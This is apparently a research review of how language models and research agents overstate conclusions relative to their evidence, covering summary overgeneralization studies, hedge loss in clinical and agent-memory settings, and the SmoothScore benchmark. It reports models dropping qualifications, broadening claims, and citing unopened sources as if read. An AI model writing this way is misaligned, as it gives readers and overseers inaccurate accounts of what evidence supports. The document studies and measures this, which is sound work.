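The following example is invented. A model has written a report on a town that replaced its streetlamps, and the report reaches four conclusions:

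| Conclusion | Decisiveness | What the body reports | Warranted strength | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new lamps clearly cut the town's electricity bill | 0.95 | The bill fell in the first winter, but so did the price of electricity | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| They will very likely outlast the old ones | 0.80 | Factory tests and a neighboring town's records agree | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Residents probably prefer the new light | 0.60 | Most people in a small street survey liked it | 0.65 | −0.05 |
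| The change has not harmed wildlife | 0.90 | Moth counts on three nights showed no drop | 0.55 | +0.35 |

The mean gap is 0.175, and half the gaps are above 0.2. Two conclusions are about right and the other two are badly overstated, but a reader who saw only the mean would think the whole report was a little too confident. If the two sound conclusions had each been understated by 0.35, the mean would have been zero. A study should therefore give the share of large gaps as well as the mean.

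These numbers are imprecise. Even if scoring were as accurate as one judge was on short answers, each gap would have an error of about 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed, about one conclusion in six would show a gap above 0.2 even if every conclusion matched its support. The mean of four gaps has an error of about 0.1, so the mean of 0.175 is only suggestive for this one report. Averaging over fifty reports with four conclusions each would reduce the error to about 0.014, provided the errors are independent.

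Those figures are probably optimistic, because they assume that a judge scores warrants as accurately as decisiveness. Judging what a set of passages supports is harder, because the judge has to notice shared sources, supply a starting probability and decide how much a limitation matters. Two careful people could easily differ by 0.2. Anyone who uses the protocol should first have several people score a sample of the warrants and check how closely they agree.

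### Controls

Human-written reports on the same questions are the most important control. Without them, a mean gap of 0.175 could reflect how conclusions are normally written, or a judge that scores every warrant too low. If the judge has the same bias towards both groups, the bias cancels when the researchers subtract one group's mean gap from the other's. The reports should be of similar length and draw on the same documents, and the judge should not know who wrote which. The questions need to match because normal wording varies by subject. Thelwall had a model rate the overall strength of claims in articles from eight journals, and the ratings were highest in the formal sciences and lowest in the humanities and social sciences.

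Repeated judging shows how much of a gap is random. Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the evaluation in *TVIR*, a benchmark for research agents, three times, and the internal consistency scores had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points out of 100. This suggests that chance had little effect on the scores, but they could still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

Changing the instructions is a tougher test. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a radiology report's conclusion was consistent with its findings. With the original prompt, Google's Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered reports. When the researchers listed the "false" answer before the "true" one and left the rest of the wording unchanged, it flagged 71%. A checker should repeat the judging with reordered options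 and reworded questions, and distrust any gap between conclusion and body text that the model no longer flags.

The judge that scores the warrant can also score it too high. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in reports to test whether judges would notice. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was comparatively poor at spotting missing links between evidence and conclusion, and the researchers suspect that it filled them in itself. In this protocol, such a judge would credit the body with arguments the author never made and so underestimate the gap between the body and the conclusions. One remedy is to require the judge to quote the passage that supports each step, and to count any step without a quotation as unsupported.

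Researchers can also test the whole procedure by planting changes in a sound report. Changing "probably" to "clearly" in one conclusion should widen the gap for that conclusion and leave the other gaps the same. Removing a limitation from the body should raise the warranted strength. If neither edit changes the scores, the protocol isn't measuring what it should.

Qualifications elsewhere in the report are harder to deal with. A limitations section describes what the evidence can support, so it belongs among the passages that set the warrant, whether it comes before the conclusion, after it or in an appendix. But it can soften the conclusion only for readers who reach it. A checker can score the conclusion once on its own, as a hurried reader would see it, and again with any caveats from the same section. If the gap is large the first time and small the second, the author stated the limits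 but put them where some readers will miss them. A general notice that AI can make mistakes should not count towards either score, because it applies equally to every claim.

### Evidence from journal articles and radiology reports

Human authors seem to state their results more firmly in conclusions than in discussions. Thelwall had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, name the main result of each article and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the author claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion had the lowest average rating in six of the eight journals. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, the three sections were about equal. The strongest claim was sometimes in the abstract and sometimes in the conclusions. Most of the differences were statistically significant, which is not surprising with about 14,000 articles.

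The model rated all three sections in one answer after reading the whole article. It may have learned that authors hedge in discussions and rated those sections lower for that reason. Thelwall considered it unnecessary to check the ratings against human readers because the study was about how language models would interpret the articles, so the results can't show how strong the claims sound to people. The sample also left out articles without all three sections, which were most of the articles in seven of the eight journals. MDPI publishes all eight.

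Even if the ratings are right, a weaker discussion does not prove that the conclusions were overstated. Authors use the discussion to raise alternative explanations, which they may then rule out, so a firmer conclusion could be entirely justified. The study compared only the wording and did not assess whether the conclusions were warranted. An earlier study of Spanish business journals, which Thelwall cites, similarly found that hedges were more common in discussions than in conclusions.

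Radiology reports are good for studying this problem because their structure is so regular. The radiologist describes the scan in a findings section and then summarizes it in a short conclusion, often called the impression. Warr and colleagues collected 30,633 reports by 23 radiologists in Oxford on cancer patients' PET/CT scans, which combine images of metabolic activity and anatomy. They left the findings unchanged and introduced errors into the conclusions by swapping left and right, changing the site of disease, replacing whole conclusions, or altering words for severity, for example from "mildly" to "markedly".

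A small model trained on these reports reached a balanced accuracy of 94.4%, which is the average of its mean detection rate across error types and the share of unaltered reports it correctly passed as consistent. Llama 3.3, the best general-purpose model working from instructions alone, reached 84.0%, though it matched the small model after training on the same task. The largest specialist model caught 96.6% of the altered severity words. This suggests that a dedicated detector for overstated conclusions might be feasible, trained on sound reports whose conclusions have been deliberately strengthened.

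Such a detector could learn to recognize the specific words in its training errors rather than learn to find errors in general. When the researchers left certain pairs of severity words out of the training errors, the models' detection rate on those words fell by 1.5 to 25.9 percentage points. The best specialist model found four of seven real errors that clinicians had later corrected. It missed three, including one in which the radiologist had left out a "not".

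The study does not measure how often radiologists overstate their conclusions, because the researchers treated every original report as consistent, even if its conclusion was overstated. Severity words also differ from hedges, since "markedly" describes how bad the disease is and "probable" describes how sure the radiologist is that it is there. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. The small model wrongly flagged 5.8% of the unaltered reports, so if 5 in every 100 reports had a real error, fewer than half of its warnings would be right.

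### Evidence from model-written reports

Researchers have rarely measured directly whether the conclusions of reports written by language models claim more than the body text supports. The closest evaluations rank reports against each other or include something similar in a broader score.

Zhao and colleagues have the best evidence that people can judge consistently how well a report's conclusions are qualified. They asked trained experts which of two reports had better-qualified conclusions. When the experts worked from general definitions, their agreement was 0.67 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.74 when the instructions named the passages to inspect in each pair. Without any criteria, their agreement on which report was better overall was only 0.37. A study of overstatement would probably need similarly specific instructions. The researchers' trained judge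 model picked the same winner as the experts in 73% to 75% of pairs, counting only verdicts that held when the order of the reports was reversed.

One of their examples shows why wording alone is a poor test. A report on the market for cell lysis devices, which break cells open for laboratory work, claimed that policy support and growth in the biomedical industry were increasing demand. It did not name a policy that would lead anyone to buy a device, or say which laboratory work was growing. The report made the claim with equal confidence throughout, so comparing hedges would not reveal the problem. A judge who asked what the stated evidence supports would give it a much lower score.

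Ma and colleagues look for contradictions inside a report. Two of the examples in their instructions to the judge describe overstated conclusions. In one, a report labels its results as restricted and later presents them as broadly applicable without justifying the change. In the other, a report's results suggest that something is unlikely to succeed, but its conclusion presents success as almost certain. The judge counts every contradiction it finds, including mismatched figures and dates, and converts the total to a score.

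The nine systems they tested scored between 76 and 92 out of 100. By their conversion table, the best system made roughly one contradiction per report and the worst made four. They did not publish a separate count of restricted results presented as general, so the scores don't show how often reports overstate their findings. The researchers suggest that longer, more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent, which would put thorough systems at a disadvantage.

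A count of contradictions would also miss most overstatements, because two statements contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. A report can say in its body that reminders "probably" caused the fall and conclude that they "clearly" did without contradicting itself. It can also report a result from two clinics and conclude that the result holds everywhere. The count would catch this second overstatement only if the body explicitly said that the result does not apply elsewhere. But the judge was told to be as strict as possible, so it may have counted some harmless differences as contradictions.

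Two other benchmarks check whether conclusions have any support at all. *DEER* (2025) includes a test of whether the conclusion synthesizes the body without adding new claims or evidence. This test would catch a conclusion about wildlife in a report that never mentioned wildlife. It might miss a claim that the conclusion states with more certainty than the body does, since the claim isn't new.

*Super Research* (2026) calculates the proportion of a report's conclusions that evidence fully supports, which is close to the figure a reader would want, but then multiplies it by a measure of how much of the expected material the report covers. A report with full support for 90% of its conclusions and 50% coverage scores 0.45. A report with full support for 50% of its conclusions and 90% coverage gets the same score, though a reader should trust the second report's conclusions much less.

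## Comparing a summary with the text it summarizes

In the simplest controlled test of overstatement, a researcher asks a model to summarize a single text and checks whether the summary has lost any of the text's qualifications. The researcher can give the same text to several models and people, which makes their summaries easy to compare. Reports usually draw on many sources, and Singha Roy and colleagues study that harder case.

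A person or a model judge can check a summary by answering a list of questions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions on certainty, including whether the summary omits words like "may" and whether it presents a speculative idea as an established fact. A summary could pass most of them and still be too broad, for example by keeping "may" but extending a result from one trial's patients to patients everywhere. The largest study of single-source summaries examined this kind of overgeneralization.

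### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts, drawn from 100 medical papers and 100 papers in general science journals. The other 600 were summaries of full medical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad claim:

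- **Generic statements** describe a whole category without saying how many of its members the result covers. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.
- **Present-tense statements** turn what happened in a study into what happens generally. An abstract said that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and GPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
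- **Action-guiding statements** turn a finding into advice. An abstract said its findings had implications for government communicators, and Claude 2 wrote that they "should consider" more formal designs.

Two researchers coded each text as "generalized" if its results included at least one such claim and "restricted" otherwise. A third, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed (kappa 0.79 to 0.95). The researchers counted a summary as overgeneralized if it was coded "generalized" and its source "restricted." They did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

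The fullest comparison covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which had generalized conclusions. The table shows the percentage of summaries with generalized conclusions under three prompts. The first asked only for a summary, the second told the model to work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
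| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the worst three models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. These figures are the percentages in the table minus the abstracts' 20%. They understate how often LLaMA 3.3 broadened a restricted claim, because a fifth of the abstracts were already general. With the simple prompt, it broadened 71 of the 80 restricted abstracts. The opposite error was rare, at 2–5% for the six newer models.

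Across all 4,300 abstract summaries, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice those for the abstracts themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee count six of the ten models as significantly worse than the abstracts, but one of the six, ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047), does not meet the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they set for this comparison. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts.

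They also conclude that newer models tend to be worse, but this is only partly true. LLaMA got worse between versions, going from 51% to 89%, but ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek did better with the simple prompt than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also ran most of the newer models through chat websites with undisclosed settings, while the table's figures for the older models come from direct access with known settings.

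For the full articles, the researchers compared three models' summaries with experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is an overstatement because an odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of probabilities when an outcome is common. For example, the odds of a generalized conclusion in LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts were 39 times the odds in the abstracts themselves, but the Llama summaries' rate of 89% was only about four and a half times the abstracts' 20%.

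### Asking for accuracy

The accuracy prompt made most models more likely to write generalized conclusions. Overall, it raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate changed most, rising from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its rate fell from 31% to 24%.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they have not tested this. A simpler possibility is that the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries. A summary counted as generalized if it contained even one broad claim, so longer summaries had more chances to be counted. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing a broad claim, 27% of three-sentence summaries and 57% of eight-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Peters and Chin-Yee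 adjusted for the prompt, the randomness setting and repeat testing, but not for summary length.

The result also comes from a single instruction that asked for accuracy without saying what kind of inaccuracy to avoid. A model could follow it by getting every number right and still write in the present tense. A later experiment with a more specific instruction had a better result, so it would be wrong to conclude that instructions can't help.

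The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, also made a difference. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7.

### Objections to the study

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the most detailed criticism, Grawitch argues that the researchers compared the models' summaries with unusually cautious texts. Abstracts in leading medical journals are short and guarded, while discussion sections interpret results and often generalize far more. A summary that goes beyond the abstract may therefore be what readers want.

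The objection fairly describes the medical abstracts, but not abstracts in general. In Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already had generalized conclusions. Thelwall's ratings also cast doubt on the idea that discussions are bolder. The discussion had the weakest claims in most of the journals, although the ratings measured the strength of claims and not their scope. The objection also doesn't explain the results for full articles, where the summaries were compared with the articles themselves and the models' odds were still 6.72 times as high.

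The choice of human summaries is a bigger problem. *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for other specialists, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers, who have reasons to hype a result, might do worse. The comparison also left out Claude, the model family that summarized abstracts most faithfully. The 4.85 figure therefore compares three models with one careful publication, and is weak evidence of whether AI summaries are broader than the ones most people would otherwise read.

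Grawitch also objects, correctly, that the study can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. Changing "did not" to "does not" in the coffee summary is a small step that many scientists would take. The dulaglutide summary omits the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week limit, and a doctor could make a worse decision without them. The study counts each summary as one overgeneralization. It measures how faithful a summary is to its source, so someone would have to assess the evidence to say how many of the broader claims were unwarranted.

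Three prompts are also too few to rank the models reliably. DeepSeek was better than ChatGPT-4o with two of the prompts and worse with the third. None of the prompts included the obvious instructions to keep the limits of the study or write in the past tense.

### Whether a generic statement claims more

The coding assumes that readers take "statins reduce the risk" to cover more people than "statins reduced the risk". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each participant rated 18 research conclusions in psychology and medicine. Six were generic, six were in the past tense, and six had a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The researchers varied which conclusions appeared in which form.

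On one question, readers rated how widely the finding applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones, and hedged versions 0.30 lower. Readers therefore took generic statements to claim more, but the difference is modest, and a yes-or-no code makes it look larger than it is.

Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the conclusions more narrowly than laypeople did, rating them 0.32 and 0.48 points lower across all three forms. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek read them more broadly, rating them 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did. A researcher might therefore write a generic sentence with a narrow group in mind, and a model or a lay reader might apply it to almost everyone.

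Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a significant result of medium size. 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often explaining that it was clear and confident. DeepSeek, like the humans, usually preferred "this study suggests".

These preferences might help explain why models write so many generics, but the researchers did not ask the models to summarize anything. The higher ratings could also be partly justified, since DeepSeek often cited other research that supported a finding, and a participant who knew that research might have given the same score. The results weaken Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation that developers make models summarize studies in the past tense, because laypeople still read past-tense conclusions much more broadly than the specialists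 did. Naming the group studied would probably be a safer way to limit a claim than using the past tense.

### Tests on newer models

All ten models in the 2025 study are now old, and no full replication on models released in 2026 appears to have been published. Grawitch informally tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a single text, the study's own article. The same generalizations did not reliably appear, but such a limited check is only weak evidence of improvement.

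The closest 2026 experiment measures certainty instead of scope. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, took 1,200 sections of hospital notes and pathology reports and used a program to find 9,184 phrases that showed how sure the doctor was about a condition, such as "possible pneumonia". They then asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B to summarize each text for another clinician. These models are newer than those in the 2025 study but well behind the current frontier.

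The summaries mentioned about half of the conditions. When they included one, they preserved the original level of certainty in only 43–46% of cases, removed the qualifying phrase entirely in 38–42%, and made the claim more tentative in about 2%. Versions rewritten for patients preserved the level of certainty even less often, in 34–39% of cases, which is worrying because patients are less able to check the evidence.

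A second prompt told the models to preserve uncertain statements and not turn them into definite ones. This raised the share of these statements preserved in the clinicians' summaries to 56–63%, which suggests that an instruction works better when it specifies the error to avoid. However, this is not a direct test of Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt, because they used different text, models and measures.

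The figures don't show exactly how often hedges disappear. About a third of the 9,184 phrases are plain denials such as "no" and "denies", which express certainty that a condition is absent, and Du and colleagues don't report the summary results separately for denials and hedges. Two people also checked a sample of their program's extractions and found it only 82% accurate. Still, shifts towards certainty were far more common than shifts away from it in every condition, and that pattern is hard to dismiss.

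Summaries may be most likely to drop informal hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined Japanese YouTube videos and found that summarizing the transcripts mostly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more common. A summary can therefore sound properly cautious even when it omits the speaker's hesitation.

### Repeated compression and stored memory

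Lost hedges add up when a research agent condenses the same material several times. If each pass kept 60% of the remaining hedges, three passes would keep 0.6³, or about 22%. The real figure could be higher, because hedges that survive one pass may be the kind that models tend to keep. But a later pass can't restore a lost hedge unless the model goes back to the source. Summaries of reasoning traces carry the same risk.

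Some agents also carry information from one conversation to the next. Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversations into short, standalone "facts", which the agent retrieves later. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studies what happens when an agent acts on these facts. In the main experiment, the agent controls access to a company's resources. It can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it when it can't determine the person's clearance.

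In one test, someone mentioned early in a conversation that an employee called Alice was now an administrator, and the conversation then moved on. Alice later lost that role. When the same conversation included the correction, the products mem0 and LangMem both updated their memory, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the conversation did not include it, both products kept the promotion as a plain fact with no sign that it was out of date, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

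Kwon's summary of the paper's result is somewhat stronger than these tests support. Kwon says the memory products turn "a casual, hedged remark" into a confident assertion, but the remarks listed in the appendix are casual without being hedged. One is "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", which expresses no doubt. The products lose the fact that somebody merely said it in passing.

Results were more mixed in a smaller test with real hedges, in which Kwon gave a third product, Zep, claims about twelve people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a fact, but it stated "rumor has it" claims as fact in 11 of 12 cases and claims attributed to someone else as fact in all 12. Zep also kept the original remark, so an agent that looked for it could still find out where the claim came from.

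Losing words like "probably" affects what agents do. Kwon put different versions of the same false claim directly into the prompts of five models. When the claim was a plain statement, all five wrongly granted 81% of requests (a figure that depended on the mix of requests). With "probably", the two Claude models granted none and the others 24–40%. Four of the five models treated "reportedly" exactly like a plain statement. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 was much better at discounting hearsay in general, wrongly granting only 5% of requests based on it.

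One remedy is to attach an "unverified" tag to the stored fact. In Kwon's access test, the tag cut wrong grants from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5. When a correct memory carried the tag, Claude Haiku 4.5 escalated 74% of requests that it could have decided. According to Kwon, a tag leaves the confident sentence intact, so a model can use the sentence and ignore the tag.

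Kwon's alternative is to store the claim in tentative form, such as "a user mentioned that Alice may be an admin". Kwon instructed the model that writes the memories to keep any sign that a claim was hedged, casual, second-hand or unverified. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. The agent still acted on confident, authoritative statements without errors or needless escalations, so the instruction did not make every memory vague.

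The scenarios were small and artificial, so they can't show how often stored memories mislead agents in ordinary use. Kwon also did not test the tag and the tentative wording under the same conditions. A second source was a more dependable safeguard. When three models could check Alice's role in a reliable staff directory, they made no wrong grants and did not need to escalate. A research agent could similarly reopen the original document before using a stored note in a conclusion.

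## Comparing a research report with the sources it cites

A report can cite a real page for every sentence and still reach a conclusion that the pages don't justify. The usual way to check a cited report is to open the page cited for each sentence and see whether it supports that sentence. This catches many faults. When Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked the deep-research modes of five commercial products this way in *DeepTRACE*, the best cited accurately 79% of the time.

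Conclusions are harder to check than individual citations because they usually draw on several sources. Suppose one source shows that text-message reminders reduce missed appointments, another shows that online booking does too, and a report concludes that a clinic with both will have hardly any missed appointments. Both citations are accurate, but neither source reports a test of the two together. They may help the same patients, so the combined effect may be smaller than the report claims.

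Singha Roy and colleagues built SmoothScore to find conclusions like this. They call a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of the claim, and the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. A smoothed claim gets past an ordinary citation check because of this partial support.

### How SmoothScore works

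One of the claims they examined comes from a report by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that they gave a web search tool. The question was which of two ways of building models that handle both images and text "appears more promising and why". One way turns a picture into a series of tokens, which the model predicts one after another, as it does words. The other, diffusion, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges, as in Stable Diffusion.

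**Extracting conclusions.** A small model, GPT-5-mini, copies the report's main conclusions word for word, usually four to eight of them. It must include any hedge or limit that appears in the same sentence or the next one, because omitting it would make the report seem to claim more than it did. From Luna's report, it copied the claim that "discrete image-token modeling appears more promising than a Stable-Diffusion-centered architecture", along with the stated scope of building a single general-purpose model.

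**Gathering evidence.** Two agents then read the full text of every document the report cites. The support agent collects passages in favor of the claim, and the skeptic agent collects passages that contradict or limit it. A paper that the report cites in favor of its conclusion can therefore also supply evidence against it. In one such paper, the support agent found that people preferred pictures from Emu3, a token-based model, to those from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. The skeptic agent found a table in the same paper in which Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automated test.

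The skeptic agent also labels each passage it finds as contradicting the claim, confirming a limit already stated in the claim, or reporting the success of a rival method. A rival method's success counts against a claim only if the claim ranks the methods. Luna's claim does, so good results for diffusion count against it.

**Grouping by aspect.** For each document, a model proposes topics that bear on the claim, which Singha Roy and colleagues call aspects, and then merges the duplicates into one list. One aspect of Luna's claim was how tokens and diffusion compare in performance and efficiency, and another was how well each fits the way language models are scaled up. The model groups every passage by aspect, regardless of which side the passage favors, so Emu3's two results against SDXL appear together.

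**Scoring.** A larger model, GPT-5, reads the claim and the sorted evidence and gives a score from 1 to 5. Each score corresponds to the smallest repair that would make the claim faithful to the evidence:

| Score | Repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the general direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present it as mixed |
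| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Luna's claim scored 4. The judge accepted that token-based training was workable and improving fast. But in several of the cited studies, diffusion or hybrid models scaled better and needed less computing, so the documents did not show that tokens were more promising overall. A search for missing hedges would probably not have flagged the claim, because it is hedged with "appears", a word that may have been copied from the question.

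The judge is told to weigh the evidence rather than count the passages on each side. For example, a report predicted that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The agents found 61 passages for the claim and 77 against, but the claim scored only 2. Many of the objections were that the method works poorly when answers are hard to check, or that other methods also do well. The method could still be one mainstream component among several if both objections were true. The same evidence would have counted much more strongly against a claim that it was the best method.

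The judge does not receive the rest of the report, so SmoothScore compares a conclusion only with the cited documents. Luna's claim would have scored 4 whether the body of the report described diffusion's better results at length or never mentioned them.

### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues scored about 5,700 claims from reports on 125 questions in four benchmarks. They tested two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models with web search, Google's Gemini Deep Research, and two open research agents, QUEST and DR Tulu. A score of 3 or more means the claim would give a reader who accepted it a materially wrong impression. The table shows the share of claims with such scores and two figures from one benchmark, ResearcherBench, on how the systems used their sources.

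| System | Claims scoring 3 or more, across four benchmarks | Documents per report | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 10 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 19 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 22 | 2% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 10 | 74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 17 | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 39 | unknown |

No system got below 22% on any benchmark. The systems differed even more in severe faults. 22–35% of Gemini's claims scored 4 or 5, compared with 1–4% of Luna's and Sol's. Scores of 5 were rare for every system, and the highest share was QUEST's 7% on one benchmark.

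These rates are for hard questions. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers kept only 35 of 167 candidate questions, choosing those that needed a lot of synthesis and had no single right answer. An agent asked for the date of a treaty has much less uncertainty to leave out of its report. The study also had no human-written reports for comparison, so it can't show how much of Luna's 23–32% is specific to language models.

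Gemini cites far more documents than the other systems, which gives the skeptic agent more places to find an objection. Systems that cited more documents tended to score worse (a rank correlation of 0.37, just short of statistical significance). But within any one system, reports that cited more documents scored about the same as those that cited fewer (a correlation of 0.03). The number of documents alone is therefore unlikely to explain Gemini's result.

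### Three recurring patterns

Three kinds of smoothing came up repeatedly when the researchers read the claims.

**Unsupported composition** joins separate findings into a conclusion that none of the sources tested, as in the example of the clinic with both reminders and online booking. Gemini wrote about cars that combine satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser mapping. Its conclusion, which scored 4, was that even a perfectly faked satellite signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". The cited documents showed that the combination makes a car much harder to fool, but they also described failures and delays.

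**Scope expansion** means stating a result from one setting as if it held generally. Sonnet 5 wrote that reinforcement learning generalizes to new situations, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, tends to memorize. This claim also scored 4, and Sonnet 5's own sources contained direct evidence that fine-tuning can generalize and sometimes does better than reinforcement learning.

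**Premature closure** means presenting an open question as settled. One report described a way for institutions to train a shared model without pooling their records. According to the report, the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence showed that the method still performs worse as the data become more varied, and that attacks on privacy remain possible. The claim scored 5. Unlike the premature closure that Bakhshi looked for in essays, readers can detect this kind only by opening the sources.

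The patterns overlap. Gemini's claim about cars is also an example of premature closure, and the researchers put Luna's image-token claim under premature closure even though it was hedged. The patterns are more useful as a checklist than for counting faults.

Agents also smoothed more when a question asked them to choose between two things. Such a question implies that one is better, and Singha Roy and colleagues think the agent drops qualifications to justify its choice. They saw something similar in broad overviews, where an agent may generalize from one finding to a whole topic. These observations come from reading the reports. A proper test would word the same question two ways, such as "which is more promising?" and "what is known about each?", and compare the scores.

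### How much the agents read

Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited on ResearcherBench (19%), and in 45 of its 65 reports it didn't open any. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 documents it cited (2%).

A snippet is unlikely to contain the qualifications from deep inside a paper, and Thelwall's ratings suggest that an abstract may leave them out too. An agent could therefore summarize everything it saw fairly and still overstate the paper. SmoothScore would penalize the overstatement because it compares the claim with the full document, whether or not the agent opened it. That seems the right standard for a report with citations, since most readers will assume that the author read the sources.

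The 2% figure for Sonnet 5 may considerably understate how much the model read. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so outside researchers can't tell how much of a page the model sees without opening it.

Opening the cited pages isn't enough either. QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench, and over half of its claims there still scored 3 or more. One likely reason is that a second model reads each page for QUEST and passes on an extract chosen to fit what QUEST was looking for. Such an extract can easily omit an unexpected objection. Giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the full documents reduced smoothing only modestly unless they were also told to match their conclusions to the evidence.

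Models can often recognize an overstatement when their only task is to check the source. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested newer systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 models, on 40 research questions from papers just accepted at a conference. The systems had to say whether anyone had already studied each question, with the accepted papers hidden from the search. In 43 cases, the systems described a cited paper as covering the whole question or all but one key part of it. An independent check found that the paper covered much less in 34 of those cases.

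One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially", and cited a paper whose tests covered other privacy settings and used a much longer history of each user.

When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. On another set of questions, they kept 230 of 245 correct claims, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. Models can usually judge a paper correctly when asked about it alone, so the fault seems to lie at least partly in how they write an answer.

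An answer that overstates its sources can also understate its own conclusion. By overstating what the earlier papers showed, the same answers made open questions sound partly settled. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the 40 questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

### How far to trust the scores

Two annotators who had helped design the SmoothScore study scored 73 claims using the judge's rubric, without knowing which system had written them. The judge gave the same score as the first annotator on 56% of claims and came within one point on 93%. The two annotators gave the same score on 58% and came within one point of each other on 96%. By that standard, the judge is about as good as a second annotator, although the two annotators probably shared an idea of what smoothing looks like from their work on the study.

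Agreement was weaker on whether a claim scores 3 or more, which matters most for the headline rates. Of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more, the first annotator agreed on only 62%. That figure is based on at most 73 claims, so it could be off by 11 percentage points or more in either direction.

If 62% held for every system, the confirmed share of claims scoring 3 or more on ResearcherBench would fall from 29% to 18% for Luna, from 60% to 37% for Sonnet 5 and from 93% to 58% for Gemini. Those would be minimums, because the annotator may also have flagged claims that the judge passed. And 62% almost certainly doesn't hold for every system. The 73 claims came from only three of them, and the mean scores show that the judge was more lenient than the annotator on Luna and harsher on the other two:

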